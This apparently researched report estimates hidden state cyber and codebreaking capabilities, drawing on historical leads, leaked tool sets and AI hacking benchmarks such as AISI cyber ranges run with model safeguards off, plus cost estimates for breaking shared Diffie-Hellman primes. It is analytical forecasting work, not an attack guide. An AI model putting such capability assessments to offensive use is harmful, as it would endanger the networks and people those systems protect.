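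Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. If outsiders detected 35 per cent of zero-days in 2024 and 40 per cent in 2025, the rise in detected zero-days from 78 to 90 would mean almost no change in the true number. Google counted more zero-days in phones in 2025 partly because researchers recovered more complete attacks, in which an intruder uses several flaws in a row. It counted fewer in browsers, which Charrier and colleagues say could be because browsers have become harder to break into or because attackers have become better at hiding.

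Observers disagree on what is visible. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 newly exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 and compares them with 82 on the US government's list. Applying capture–recapture to such lists can underestimate the total, because their compilers read each other's reports. When a compiler copies a flaw from another list, the overlap grows and the estimated total shrinks.

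In one case outsiders know roughly how large a mostly unpublished stock is. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic has announced more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software with AI, and that only 126 have been published in the public catalogue of flaws. That is about half of one per cent. Some of the findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and a flaw is not yet a working exploit. Still, someone who saw only the published entries and assumed they were only 10 per cent of the stock would have estimated it at 1,260.

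### The tools that never enter the sample

Dividing the number of tools detected by a detected share corrects for tools that outsiders missed by chance, but not for tools they had almost no chance of seeing. Suppose a state uses 150 ordinary tools, of which outsiders detect 40 per cent, and 50 excellent ones, of which they detect 2 per cent. They will see about 61 tools, 60 of them ordinary. Dividing 61 by 0.4 gives about 152, which accounts for the ordinary tools but leaves out nearly all the excellent ones.

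More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The wartime analysts could have recorded thousands more tanks without learning anything about assault guns. A different kind of source might help, such as a leak that exposes tools their owner never used. Ruggles and Brodie mention that separate estimates of gun production at the time correctly contradicted the low figures for assault guns, but the analysts didn't adopt them. When two methods give different answers, a forecaster should find out what each one leaves out before choosing between them.

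Even a correct count of an agency's exploits is little help in judging how powerful its best one is. One exploit that silently takes over any phone may be more useful to a spy agency than a hundred that work only on old office software. According to Benton, the private stock that Ablon and Bogart studied was about as large as some experts believed the US government's to be, but the two may not have been equally dangerous.

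The tank formula can't estimate how powerful the best unseen exploit is. It works because tanks' serial numbers are evenly spaced and tanks with high numbers are no harder to capture than those with low ones. The power of exploits has no regular spacing, and the best ones are harder to catch because owners hide them and save them for important occasions. If outsiders had caught 90 of 225 tools at random, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the best was among them. The real chance is lower because the fraction of the best tools that outsiders catch is smaller.

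The best specimen anyone has caught therefore sets a lower bound on what its owner could do at the time. When Symantec identified the 2007 version of Stuxnet in 2013, the lower bound on what its makers could do in 2007 rose, more than five years after they had reached that level.

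## What leaks and late disclosures show about the hidden lead

To measure a hidden lead, a forecaster needs to know when the owner made a discovery and when outsiders made the same one. A captured tool does not reveal that gap, and outsiders usually learn the owner's date only from a leak or a late disclosure, often long after the lead has ended. Codebreaking offers some of the best cases because both academics and agencies date their papers.

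### Public-key encryption

In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the key that unlocks it private.

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis was intrigued by an older idea, classified in the United States, in which the receiver alone hides the message. In January 1970 he showed that encryption without a shared secret was possible, though his scheme needed impractically large tables. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

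Academics caught up quickly. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, with a method close to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in 1977. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

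GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead with the idea, four with Cocks's method and two with Williamson's. It does not seem to have been ahead in using any of them. In December 1977, when RSA was already public, Ellis wrote that his colleagues were only then considering possible applications.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, and compares the results. The same key acts on both messages, so part of its effect cancels out. The differences that turn up unusually often give clues to the key.

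In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) disclosed that the IBM team that designed DES, the US standard cipher from 1977, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the reasons for the design secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

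Some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis appeared in academic work in 1988. Biham and Shamir then used the technique in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990) to attack weakened versions of DES with up to 15 of its 16 rounds of scrambling. The lead was therefore about 16 years. It may have been longer for the NSA, since Coppersmith does not say when the agency learned of the technique.

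IBM had published the cipher without explaining its design. The missing explanation was a clue to the hidden lead, but many outsiders misread it as a sign of a deliberate weakness. Coppersmith replied that the secrecy had protected a hidden strength. Even the best attack that Biham and Shamir had found on the full cipher required the target's machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

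### The SHA-0 hash standard

A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. People sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so the signature is safe only if nobody can make a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint.

In 1994 NIST, the US standards agency, announced that government mathematicians had found "a minor flaw" in its hash standard. NIST replaced the original version, now called SHA-0, with a corrected one, SHA-1. Academics published the first attack on SHA-0 in 1998, according to the IETF's *Security Considerations for the SHA-0 and SHA-1 Message-Digest Algorithms*. The attack needed about two billion billion operations. In August 2004, NIST reported that researchers had broken SHA-0 but not the full SHA-1 (NIST, 2004).

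The lead was four years if the government had only a theoretical attack in 1994, and ten if it could already produce collisions. The announcement may have shortened the lead, because academics learned from it that there was a weakness to find.

### The forged signature in Flame

In May 2012, security researchers discovered Flame, a spy program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, using a Microsoft signature that its makers had forged with a collision in MD5, an older hash function. *The Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, attributed it to the United States and Israel.

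Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had helped break website security with an MD5 collision in 2008, first assumed that the makers of the Flame malware had used his method. His institute, CWI, announced that he had found they used an unknown variant. Because the published method had been available since June 2009, Stevens thought work on the variant had probably begun before then, according to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*.

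The attack variant used in Flame was new, but Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimated that it took about 27 times as much computation as the public method. Even with ideal settings, it would have taken four times as much. They found no sign of superior techniques. Flame's makers might have hidden better ones, but Fillinger and Stevens think this unlikely, because nobody then knew how much could be learned from a single forged certificate. Makers worried about exposing their knowledge could also have used the public tools.

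Flame's makers were at least two years ahead on this variant of the forgery, because the program was active by 2010 and outsiders learned of the variant in 2012. But they had roughly no lead in the broader ability to forge such a signature. A file from 2007 may be an early version of Flame, but there is no proof that it already used the forgery.

### What the leaked cyber tools were like

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. One budget document mentioned an investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". In *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2013) thought the NSA very probably knew techniques that academics had not discovered, but doubted that these techniques could break modern ciphers in practice.

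Der Spiegel's *Inside the NSA's War on Internet Security* (2014) published documents that supported these doubts. The NSA had trouble with several freely available encryption programs, including PGP for email and TrueCrypt for disks. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *On the new Snowden documents* (2014), found only one significant piece of codebreaking news, a student's summer project from 2008. The agency more often stole keys or weakened commercial products. Its methods for identifying users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, were naive compared with published research, although an agency that taps so many internet cables should have found Tor a fairly easy target.

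Green also warned that a file collection like Snowden's might contain no sign of a mathematical breakthrough even if the NSA had made one, because most of the files were written for analysts and operations staff, and the agency hides its codebreaking methods even from them. The recorded failures are better evidence against a breakthrough than the lack of any mention of one. But ordinary analysts would report the same failures if the NSA saved a breakthrough for a few important targets.

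*Equation Group* (2015), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes more impressive capabilities. The Equation Group, presumably part of the NSA, had been hacking since at least 2001. It could rewrite the built-in software of hard disks so its tools survived when the owner erased the disk. Kaspersky had never seen anything like this technique and found only a few victims of it. The group's Fanny worm, apparently built in July 2008, used the same Windows shortcut flaw as Stuxnet. Kaspersky's products blocked the worm that December, but outsiders identified the flaw only in 2010.

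Even this group used ordinary methods where they were good enough. It relied on publicly known ciphers. It also captured an exploit from the hackers behind the 2009 Aurora attacks and used it against government officials in Afghanistan.

The group's code also contains strings that seem to include a count of infections, which rose by about 4,500 between 30 July and 16 October 2008. Kaspersky estimated roughly 2,000 new infections a month, but had identified only a little over 500 victims in total. If the strings do count infections, Kaspersky had identified about as many victims as the group infected in eight days.

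In 2016 and 2017 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published many of the NSA's tools. In *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers*, Schneier (2017) counted eight Windows flaws that the tools exploited and assumed that the thieves took the files in 2012 or 2013. Microsoft had fixed three of the flaws by then. It fixed another in 2014, after somebody found attackers using it, and the last four only in 2017, after the NSA warned it.

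Outsiders exposed one of five zero-days in about four years. At the yearly rediscovery rate of 6 per cent that Ablon and Bogart found, an owner would expect to lose about one of the five in that time. At 17.5 per cent, the owner would expect to lose two or three but would still have about a one-in-seven chance of losing no more than one, so five flaws are too few to tell which rate is right.

Rivals may get hold of a secret before the public learns of it. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the espionage group Buckeye was using a version of one of the NSA's tools in March 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) links Buckeye to China. The NSA had therefore lost its lead over the group before the public knew the tool existed, however the group got it.

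The CIA's tools, described in the Vault 7 documents that WikiLeaks published in March 2017, were less remarkable. Technical analysts found them "not particularly sophisticated", according to Segal's *Wikileaks and the CIA* (2017). The tools didn't break the encryption of messaging apps such as Signal, but a spy who controls a phone can read the messages on its screen. WikiLeaks suggested that a CIA team collected other hackers' techniques in order to frame them. The Intercept's *WikiLeaks Files Show the CIA Repurposing Foreign Hacking Code to Save Time* (2017) gives a simpler explanation, that reusing code saved the CIA time.

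The best view of a Chinese supplier came in February 2024, when somebody posted more than 570 files from i-Soon, a company that hacked for Chinese state agencies. OSSIR's *i s00n* (2024) lists ordinary remote-control features, such as copying files, running commands and recording keystrokes. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes staff who complained about low pay and once hacked a university not on their client's list. HarfangLab, a French security company, thought i-Soon's ability to influence social media was exaggerated.

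Researchers at the security company SentinelOne, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), concluded that i-Soon had apparently broken into at least 14 governments. It needed only ordinary tools to do so, so a long list of victims is poor evidence of a technical lead. The i-Soon leak is also a poor guide to China's best tools, since a state may keep those for its own agencies.

### Range, median and bias

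The table lists the six cases with usable dates. GCHQ's work appears once, dated from Cocks's practical method, and the entry for Flame is based on what the forgery could achieve.

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Owner's work revealed | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical public-key encryption | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 4 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 16 |
| Weakness in SHA-0 | 1994 or earlier | 1998 | 1994, without the method | 4 or more |
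| Forged MD5 signature (Flame) | 2010 or earlier | 2008 | 2012 | About 0 |
| Windows shortcut flaw (Fanny) | 2008 | 2010 | 2015 | 2 |
| Windows flaw (EternalBlue) | 2012 or earlier | 2017 | 2017 | 5 or more |

The leads range from about zero to 16 years, with a median of four years. Excluding the two software flaws doesn't change the median. Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA used its EternalBlue exploit, part of the Shadow Brokers' collection, for more than five years. That lead ended because the theft led the NSA to warn Microsoft, and it might otherwise have lasted much longer.

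Six cases are a small sample, and they weren't picked at random. All six probably come from the United States and its close allies, so they reveal little about Russia or China. The i-Soon files show what one Chinese contractor sold, but not when anyone discovered a new method.

The sample leaves out secrets that never came out. If four other discoveries, each more than ten years ahead, were still hidden, the median lead across all ten would be at least 7.5 years. But the sample also leaves out subjects on which an agency had no lead, because nobody discloses the absence of a discovery. Adding six such subjects to the original cases would bring the median down to zero. Writers on the NSA's abilities often mention differential cryptanalysis because its 16-year lead is so striking, which makes long leads seem more common than they are.

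The size of the lead also depends on the kind of capability. A mathematical method can stay useful for decades because people are slow to replace ciphers, while an exploit may work only until the next update. In operations, an agency with ordinary methods can still be ahead because it has access that others lack, such as taps on cables or a database of stolen keys. It is better to estimate these leads separately than to apply the four-year median to all of them.

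### Whether the leads have shrunk

Brian Snow, the NSA's former technical director for protecting US information systems, said in 2010 that the agency was still ahead in cryptography by "a small handful of years, on average" (Waters, 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). He added that the gap had been huge in the 1980s but was now very small (Pickens, *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*). His account agrees with the table, but he gave no examples and may have wanted to defend his old employer's reputation.

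Shamir, on the same panel, thought the NSA had once been behind. He had looked through hundreds of declassified titles from the agency's technical journals and found nothing on public-key cryptography. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel don't always use the same terms. GCHQ's experience supports him. Its staff called their discovery "non-secret encryption", so a search of their titles for "public key" would have missed it.

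An internal NSA paper from 1989 is better evidence, because its writers had no public audience to impress. *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community*, by the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2008), describes the paper's imaginary debate about sharing codebreaking technology with other countries. Both sides accept that public expertise is growing quickly. The side against sharing relies less on better mathematics than on the gap between what academics know and what people use. That advantage can last even if academics catch up completely, as the continued use of MD5 showed.

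Blaze found the technical evidence mixed. Skipjack, an NSA cipher, had resisted new public attacks by a narrow but apparently solid margin, which suggested that the NSA was far ahead, but the flaw in SHA-0 and weaknesses in Clipper, a government encryption system, suggested otherwise. He suspected that the agency still had a large lead in areas that interested civilians less, such as making sense of unknown radio signals. Diffie similarly said in 2010 that many problems arise only in real eavesdropping, which academics can't legally do.

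The NSA can read everything academics publish while keeping its own results secret, and it has far more money for research than most universities. If it absorbed all public work, it could keep its lead indefinitely. But its naive methods against Tor show that an agency does not always use what others have published, and Flame's makers chose a method that needed more computation than the public one.

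Leads in individual exploits are probably shrinking as AI helps more people find the same flaws. Leads in mathematics could grow again if the owner of a powerful unreleased model used it for codebreaking. In late 2026, officials in the United States and Britain warned of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. For a heavily studied area of cryptography, a lead of zero to five years is still a reasonable first guess, with perhaps a one-in-six chance of a much longer one. That guess would be too confident for signals work that outsiders cannot legally attempt, because none of these cases shows how long the lead is there.

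## Public tools as a floor for what states can do

A well-staffed state can do anything a free or commercial tool can do, at least as well, because it can get the same tool. Public tools therefore set a floor for any estimate of a state's ability, even when the forecaster knows nothing about its secret tools. The forecaster can raise that floor as soon as a better public tool comes out, without waiting for a leak.

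### Hacking frameworks

Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a free collection of published exploits in a common format. The user picks an exploit, a target and an action to carry out after the break-in. Security-testing companies buy Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, to imitate an intruder who is already inside a client's network. It sends commands to captured computers, helps its operator move from one machine to another and disguises its traffic as ordinary web browsing. Sliver, a free program, does much the same. Criminals and state hackers use these tools too.

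A public tool sets a floor only for the specific task it performs. If Metasploit contains a reliable exploit for an old version of a mail server, almost any state with a hacking unit can break into servers that still run that version. The exploit isn't evidence that the state can break into an updated server.

The floor also depends on skilled staff, though less than it used to. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a trial that gave people eight hours and an August 2025 chatbot to solve hacking puzzles. Both novices and technically trained people found the harder puzzles very difficult. With newer AI agents, people who know nothing about hacking can solve all of them.

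A state that uses public tools may still have much better ones. Public tools save money and time, and they are often good enough, as i-Soon's success with ordinary tools suggests. They also hide the attacker's identity, because so many people use Cobalt Strike that finding it on a network hardly narrows the list of suspects.

Hackers can also use public tools to keep better ones hidden. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid its own backdoor in an update to SolarWinds network-management software, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then installed Cobalt Strike on the few networks that interested them most. Microsoft's analysts found that the hackers had carefully kept the two programs apart, apparently so that a victim who discovered Cobalt Strike would not find the backdoor.

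Seeing a state use a public tool should therefore lower an estimate of its abilities only slightly. Suppose a state with excellent private tools uses public ones in 70 per cent of its operations, and a state without excellent private tools does so in 95 per cent. A forecaster who started with a 50 per cent chance that the state has excellent private tools should lower it to 42 per cent after seeing one operation with a public tool.

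### How soon states adopt published exploits

States can start using a published exploit quickly. The Shadow Brokers released the NSA's EternalBlue exploit in April 2017, and four weeks later North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world. A flaw in Log4j, a component of many Java programs, became public in December 2021, and within five days Microsoft reported that groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Turkey were using it. In December 2025 Amazon saw Chinese state-linked groups trying to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in popular software for building websites, within hours of its disclosure. Some of the attackers Amazon watched used published code that did not work.

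These cases are well known partly because they were fast, so the typical delay is probably longer. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that defenders sometimes have only days to fix a flaw after it is disclosed. AI companies also report that state-linked groups use their models to analyse newly disclosed flaws. It is reasonable to assume that a capable state can use a working public exploit within days or weeks.

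### AI models as public tools

Public AI models that can hack also raise the floor, and outsiders can measure their ability directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80 per cent time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

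In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the faster trend implied. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

Other researchers have found similar rates. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of about 5 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks in general, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from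 results by METR, a research non-profit. METR gave a figure of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

| Source of estimate | Type of task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months |
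| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | About 3.6 months |

The studies agree much less on the level of capability than on the doubling time. Peters found that the best models of June 2025 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 6 minutes. Lyptus Research put the best models of February 2026 at about three hours. If the two figures were comparable, the time horizon would have doubled every seven weeks, far faster than either study found, so most of the difference must come from the methods. For example, Peters gave the models one try at each task and took all the longer tasks from hacking contests. A forecaster should therefore take the public level and the doubling time from the same set of tests.

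The level also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model can use. When Lyptus Research raised the cap from two million tokens to ten million, the time horizon of one model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If time horizons double every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. In a separate study of simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular skill from the operator.

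A rich state can therefore get more out of a public model than the published score suggests. It can also write better software to direct the model than AISI, which deliberately uses a simple setup. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a lack of such software does not hold back state-backed groups, and that others can easily copy it once someone publishes it.

Some of these tests are now too easy for the best public models. AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

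By December 2026 two newer OpenAI models could attack a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved this range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones.

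### How far open-weight models lag

AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, a version that a foreign agency cannot count on getting. A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can block requests, watch for misuse and ban users. But anyone can run an open-weight model in private. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could easily train GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, to accept any request, and could run it on eight specialised chips in a warehouse. The best open-weight model is therefore a floor for what almost any state can do, while the best closed model is a floor only for states that can use it freely.

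The floor set by open-weight models is several months behind the one set by closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on longer attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a four-month lag in hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months.

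A large gap in test scores can reflect a short gap in time. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 per cent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent. Earlier that month, however, CAISI had reported only 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, a leading US model in April. Scores on this test were rising so fast that a model a few months behind could get less than half the leader's score.

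Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June 2026. The two performed about equally on three new ranges, and neither completed AISI's hardest one. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, so the lag was still about four months for the model and five for the weights.

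The public version of Moonshot's model may understate what the company can do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. If Moonshot kept an earlier copy and China's government can get it, the government has access to a better hacking model than the public does.

### What governments and analysts expected

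On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking sooner than industry expected. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They also thought AI was making attacks easier and leaving less time to react after someone discovers a flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*.

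The forecast of "months" is hard to check because it has no threshold or end date. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted it more specifically, as a warning that advanced hacking ability would be broadly available to the public within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no classified evidence. Under that interpretation, the warning had largely come true by November, when anyone could download a model that matched June's best closed model on three of AISI's ranges.

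Estimates of China's position varied more. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, written in mid-2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that in most assessments China either already had models like Mythos and GPT-5.5 or would develop them in slightly less than a year. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee told CyberScoop that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American AI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

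Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that by October at least one Chinese company had a model that could carry out long attacks about as well as the best American model of June. It is unclear whether China's agencies have anything better.

### From a public level to a hidden one

If a hidden actor is ahead of the public frontier and progress is steady, its level today is the level that the public will reach after the lead has passed. This gives a simple formula:

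hidden level = public level × 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the best public models can do tasks that take an expert 4 hours, and this length doubles every 4.5 months. A hidden model with a 9-month lead would be two doublings ahead, so it could do 16-hour tasks. With a 3-month lead the length would be about 6 hours, and with an 18-month lead it would be 64 hours. The table also covers a faster and a slower doubling time.

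| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 months | 7 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| 9 months | 23 hours | 16 hours | 9 hours |
| 18 months | 128 hours | 64 hours | 19 hours |

The answer is of little use without good evidence for the lead. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, raising the lead from 3 months to 18 multiplies the answer by ten, while a twofold error in the public level changes it only twofold. A forecaster who borrowed the four-year median lead from the codebreaking cases would get about 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, but there is no reason to think that leads from that slower-moving field apply to AI.

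A convincing estimate of the lead should rest on a known advantage. A US executive order of June 2026, for instance, calls for a 30-day review of new frontier models before their release. If officials could also use the models for hacking during that review, they would have a one-month lead, and the hidden level in the example would be 4.7 hours. An estimate of a longer lead needs other evidence, such as signs that the state has trained a better model itself or has access to a company's unreleased one.

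When the lead is uncertain, it is better to put probabilities on several leads and convert each one than to convert their average. If leads of 3, 9 and 18 months are equally likely, the hidden levels are about 6, 16 and 64 hours. Their average is about 29 hours, because the longest lead raises it so much, while converting the average lead of 10 months gives about 19 hours. The median, 16 hours, is a better summary than either figure, as long as the forecaster also reports the range from 6 to 64.

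The formula also assumes smooth progress, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range and GPT-6 Astra solved it every time. A lead of one model generation could therefore decide whether an attack works, or make no difference to it. AISI's longest short-form task takes an expert 12 hours, so an estimate of 16 or 64 hours is beyond what those tests can measure.

### Benchmarks and real operations

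One objection to using these scores is that tests leave out much of what makes real hacking hard. In The Last Ones, the model starts inside a network that nobody is defending. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Failed attempts cost only money in a test, but on a real network a single failure may alert the defenders.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Noise matters a great deal in a long attack because the risk of detection accumulates. If each of 32 steps has a 2 per cent chance of alerting somebody, the attacker finishes unnoticed about half the time, but only 3 per cent of the time if the chance is 10 per cent a step. Newer models may be quieter. Irregular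 also gave GPT-6 Astra 22 shorter tasks, some about evading defences, and it solved 20 at least once.

Estimating how much damage a given score implies is even harder. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts how AI that could solve certain benchmark tasks would change one kind of attack. The experts disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, and their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

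A benchmark score is therefore a firm floor for what a state can do on tasks like those in the test, and a weaker one for operations against a defended network. A state can exceed it on both, because testers usually make the model work alone, while a state can pair it with experienced hackers who choose the target, correct its mistakes and take over the delicate steps. The best state teams may also do things that no public model can, such as the elite challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed. The formula estimates only what a state's AI can do, so the state's overall ability may be much higher.

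### States that lag behind companies

The formula also works for a state behind the public frontier, with a negative lead. If the doubling time is 4.5 months, a state six months behind can do tasks of about 1.6 hours when the best public models can do tasks of 4 hours.

There are good reasons to think that many agencies are behind. CSIS says that there are few technical experts on AI and that nearly all of them work in the private sector. It also mentions a report that Mythos could break into the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If the government already had an equally good tool and had tested its own defences with it, it would probably have found and fixed many of the weaknesses. The report is only weak evidence that the government lacked such a tool, because the people who attack foreign networks and the people who defend American ones often work separately.

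Open-weight models limit how far a state has to lag behind the public frontier. If these models are 4 to 7 months behind it, any state that can run one can do tasks of between 1.4 and 2.2 hours in the example. An agency can still fall further behind if it has to check a foreign model for hidden flaws, install it on an isolated network and train its staff before using it. If the best open-weight model is five months behind and the agency takes another three months to start using it, the agency can do tasks of about 70 minutes in the example.

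## Estimating from money, staff, chips and electricity

A large capability is easier to hide than all the money, skilled people, machines and electricity needed to build it, because some of these leave records that the owner doesn't control. A forecaster can estimate what a capability would cost and whether a particular actor could have paid for it. If the cost is far beyond the actor's means, the actor probably doesn't have the capability. If the actor could easily have paid, it may have the capability, but the forecaster still needs a reason to think that the actor wanted it and succeeded in building it.

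### The price of breaking shared keys

The 2015 Logjam paper estimated the cost of one suspected NSA ability, breaking a common form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange. This exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. The computers first agree on a large prime *p* and a second number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by *p*. The other picks *b* and sends the remainder for gᵇ. Each can then work out the remainder for gᵃᵇ, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper has to work backwards from the remainders to *a* or *b*, which takes an enormous amount of computing if *p* is large.

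As Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues pointed out in the paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, most of this work depends only on *p*, and millions of servers used the same few primes. An attacker can do the slow part once for each prime and then break individual connections cheaply. For a prime of 512 bits (binary digits), the researchers did the slow part in a week, and each key then took about a minute. Many servers used primes of 1,024 bits, which were too large to test, so they estimated the cost in steps:

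1. They began with 768 bits, where earlier records gave some guidance, and estimated 36,500 core-years. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.
2. A standard formula for the best published method implied that 1,024 bits would take 1,220 times as long, or about 45 million core-years.
3. About 10 million of these core-years would go on sieving, a search for useful relations between numbers. Sieving is easy to divide among special-purpose chips. Three million chips at about $2 each could finish it in a year, for about $8 million including design.
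4. The other 35 million would go on solving a huge system of equations, which is harder to divide. Titan, then the most powerful American supercomputer, would need 117 years. Enough such machines to finish in a year would cost $11 billion. If special chips cut this 80-fold, as an earlier study had estimated for a similar problem, the price would fall to the order of hundreds of millions of dollars.

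Adrian and colleagues compared this with a budget from the Snowden documents, which gave the US codebreaking programme, including the NSA, $10.5 billion in 2012. Ordinary supercomputers would have cost more than that year's budget, but special chips would have cost only a few per cent of it. Breaking a single widely used prime would have let the agency read traffic to about two-thirds of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that used a standard protocol. They concluded that the NSA could plausibly have done this.

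Other leaked files fitted the idea, describing a system that decrypted VPN traffic just by listening and needed the same inputs as this attack. But the agency could have obtained the keys in other ways, such as by hacking routers. The files also mention a target of 100,000 keys an hour. Adrian and colleagues estimated 30 core-days for each 1,024-bit key, so meeting the target this way could have required 72 million cores running continuously. That is about seven times the capacity of the sieving chips in their estimate, but at $2 a chip the agency could still have afforded it.

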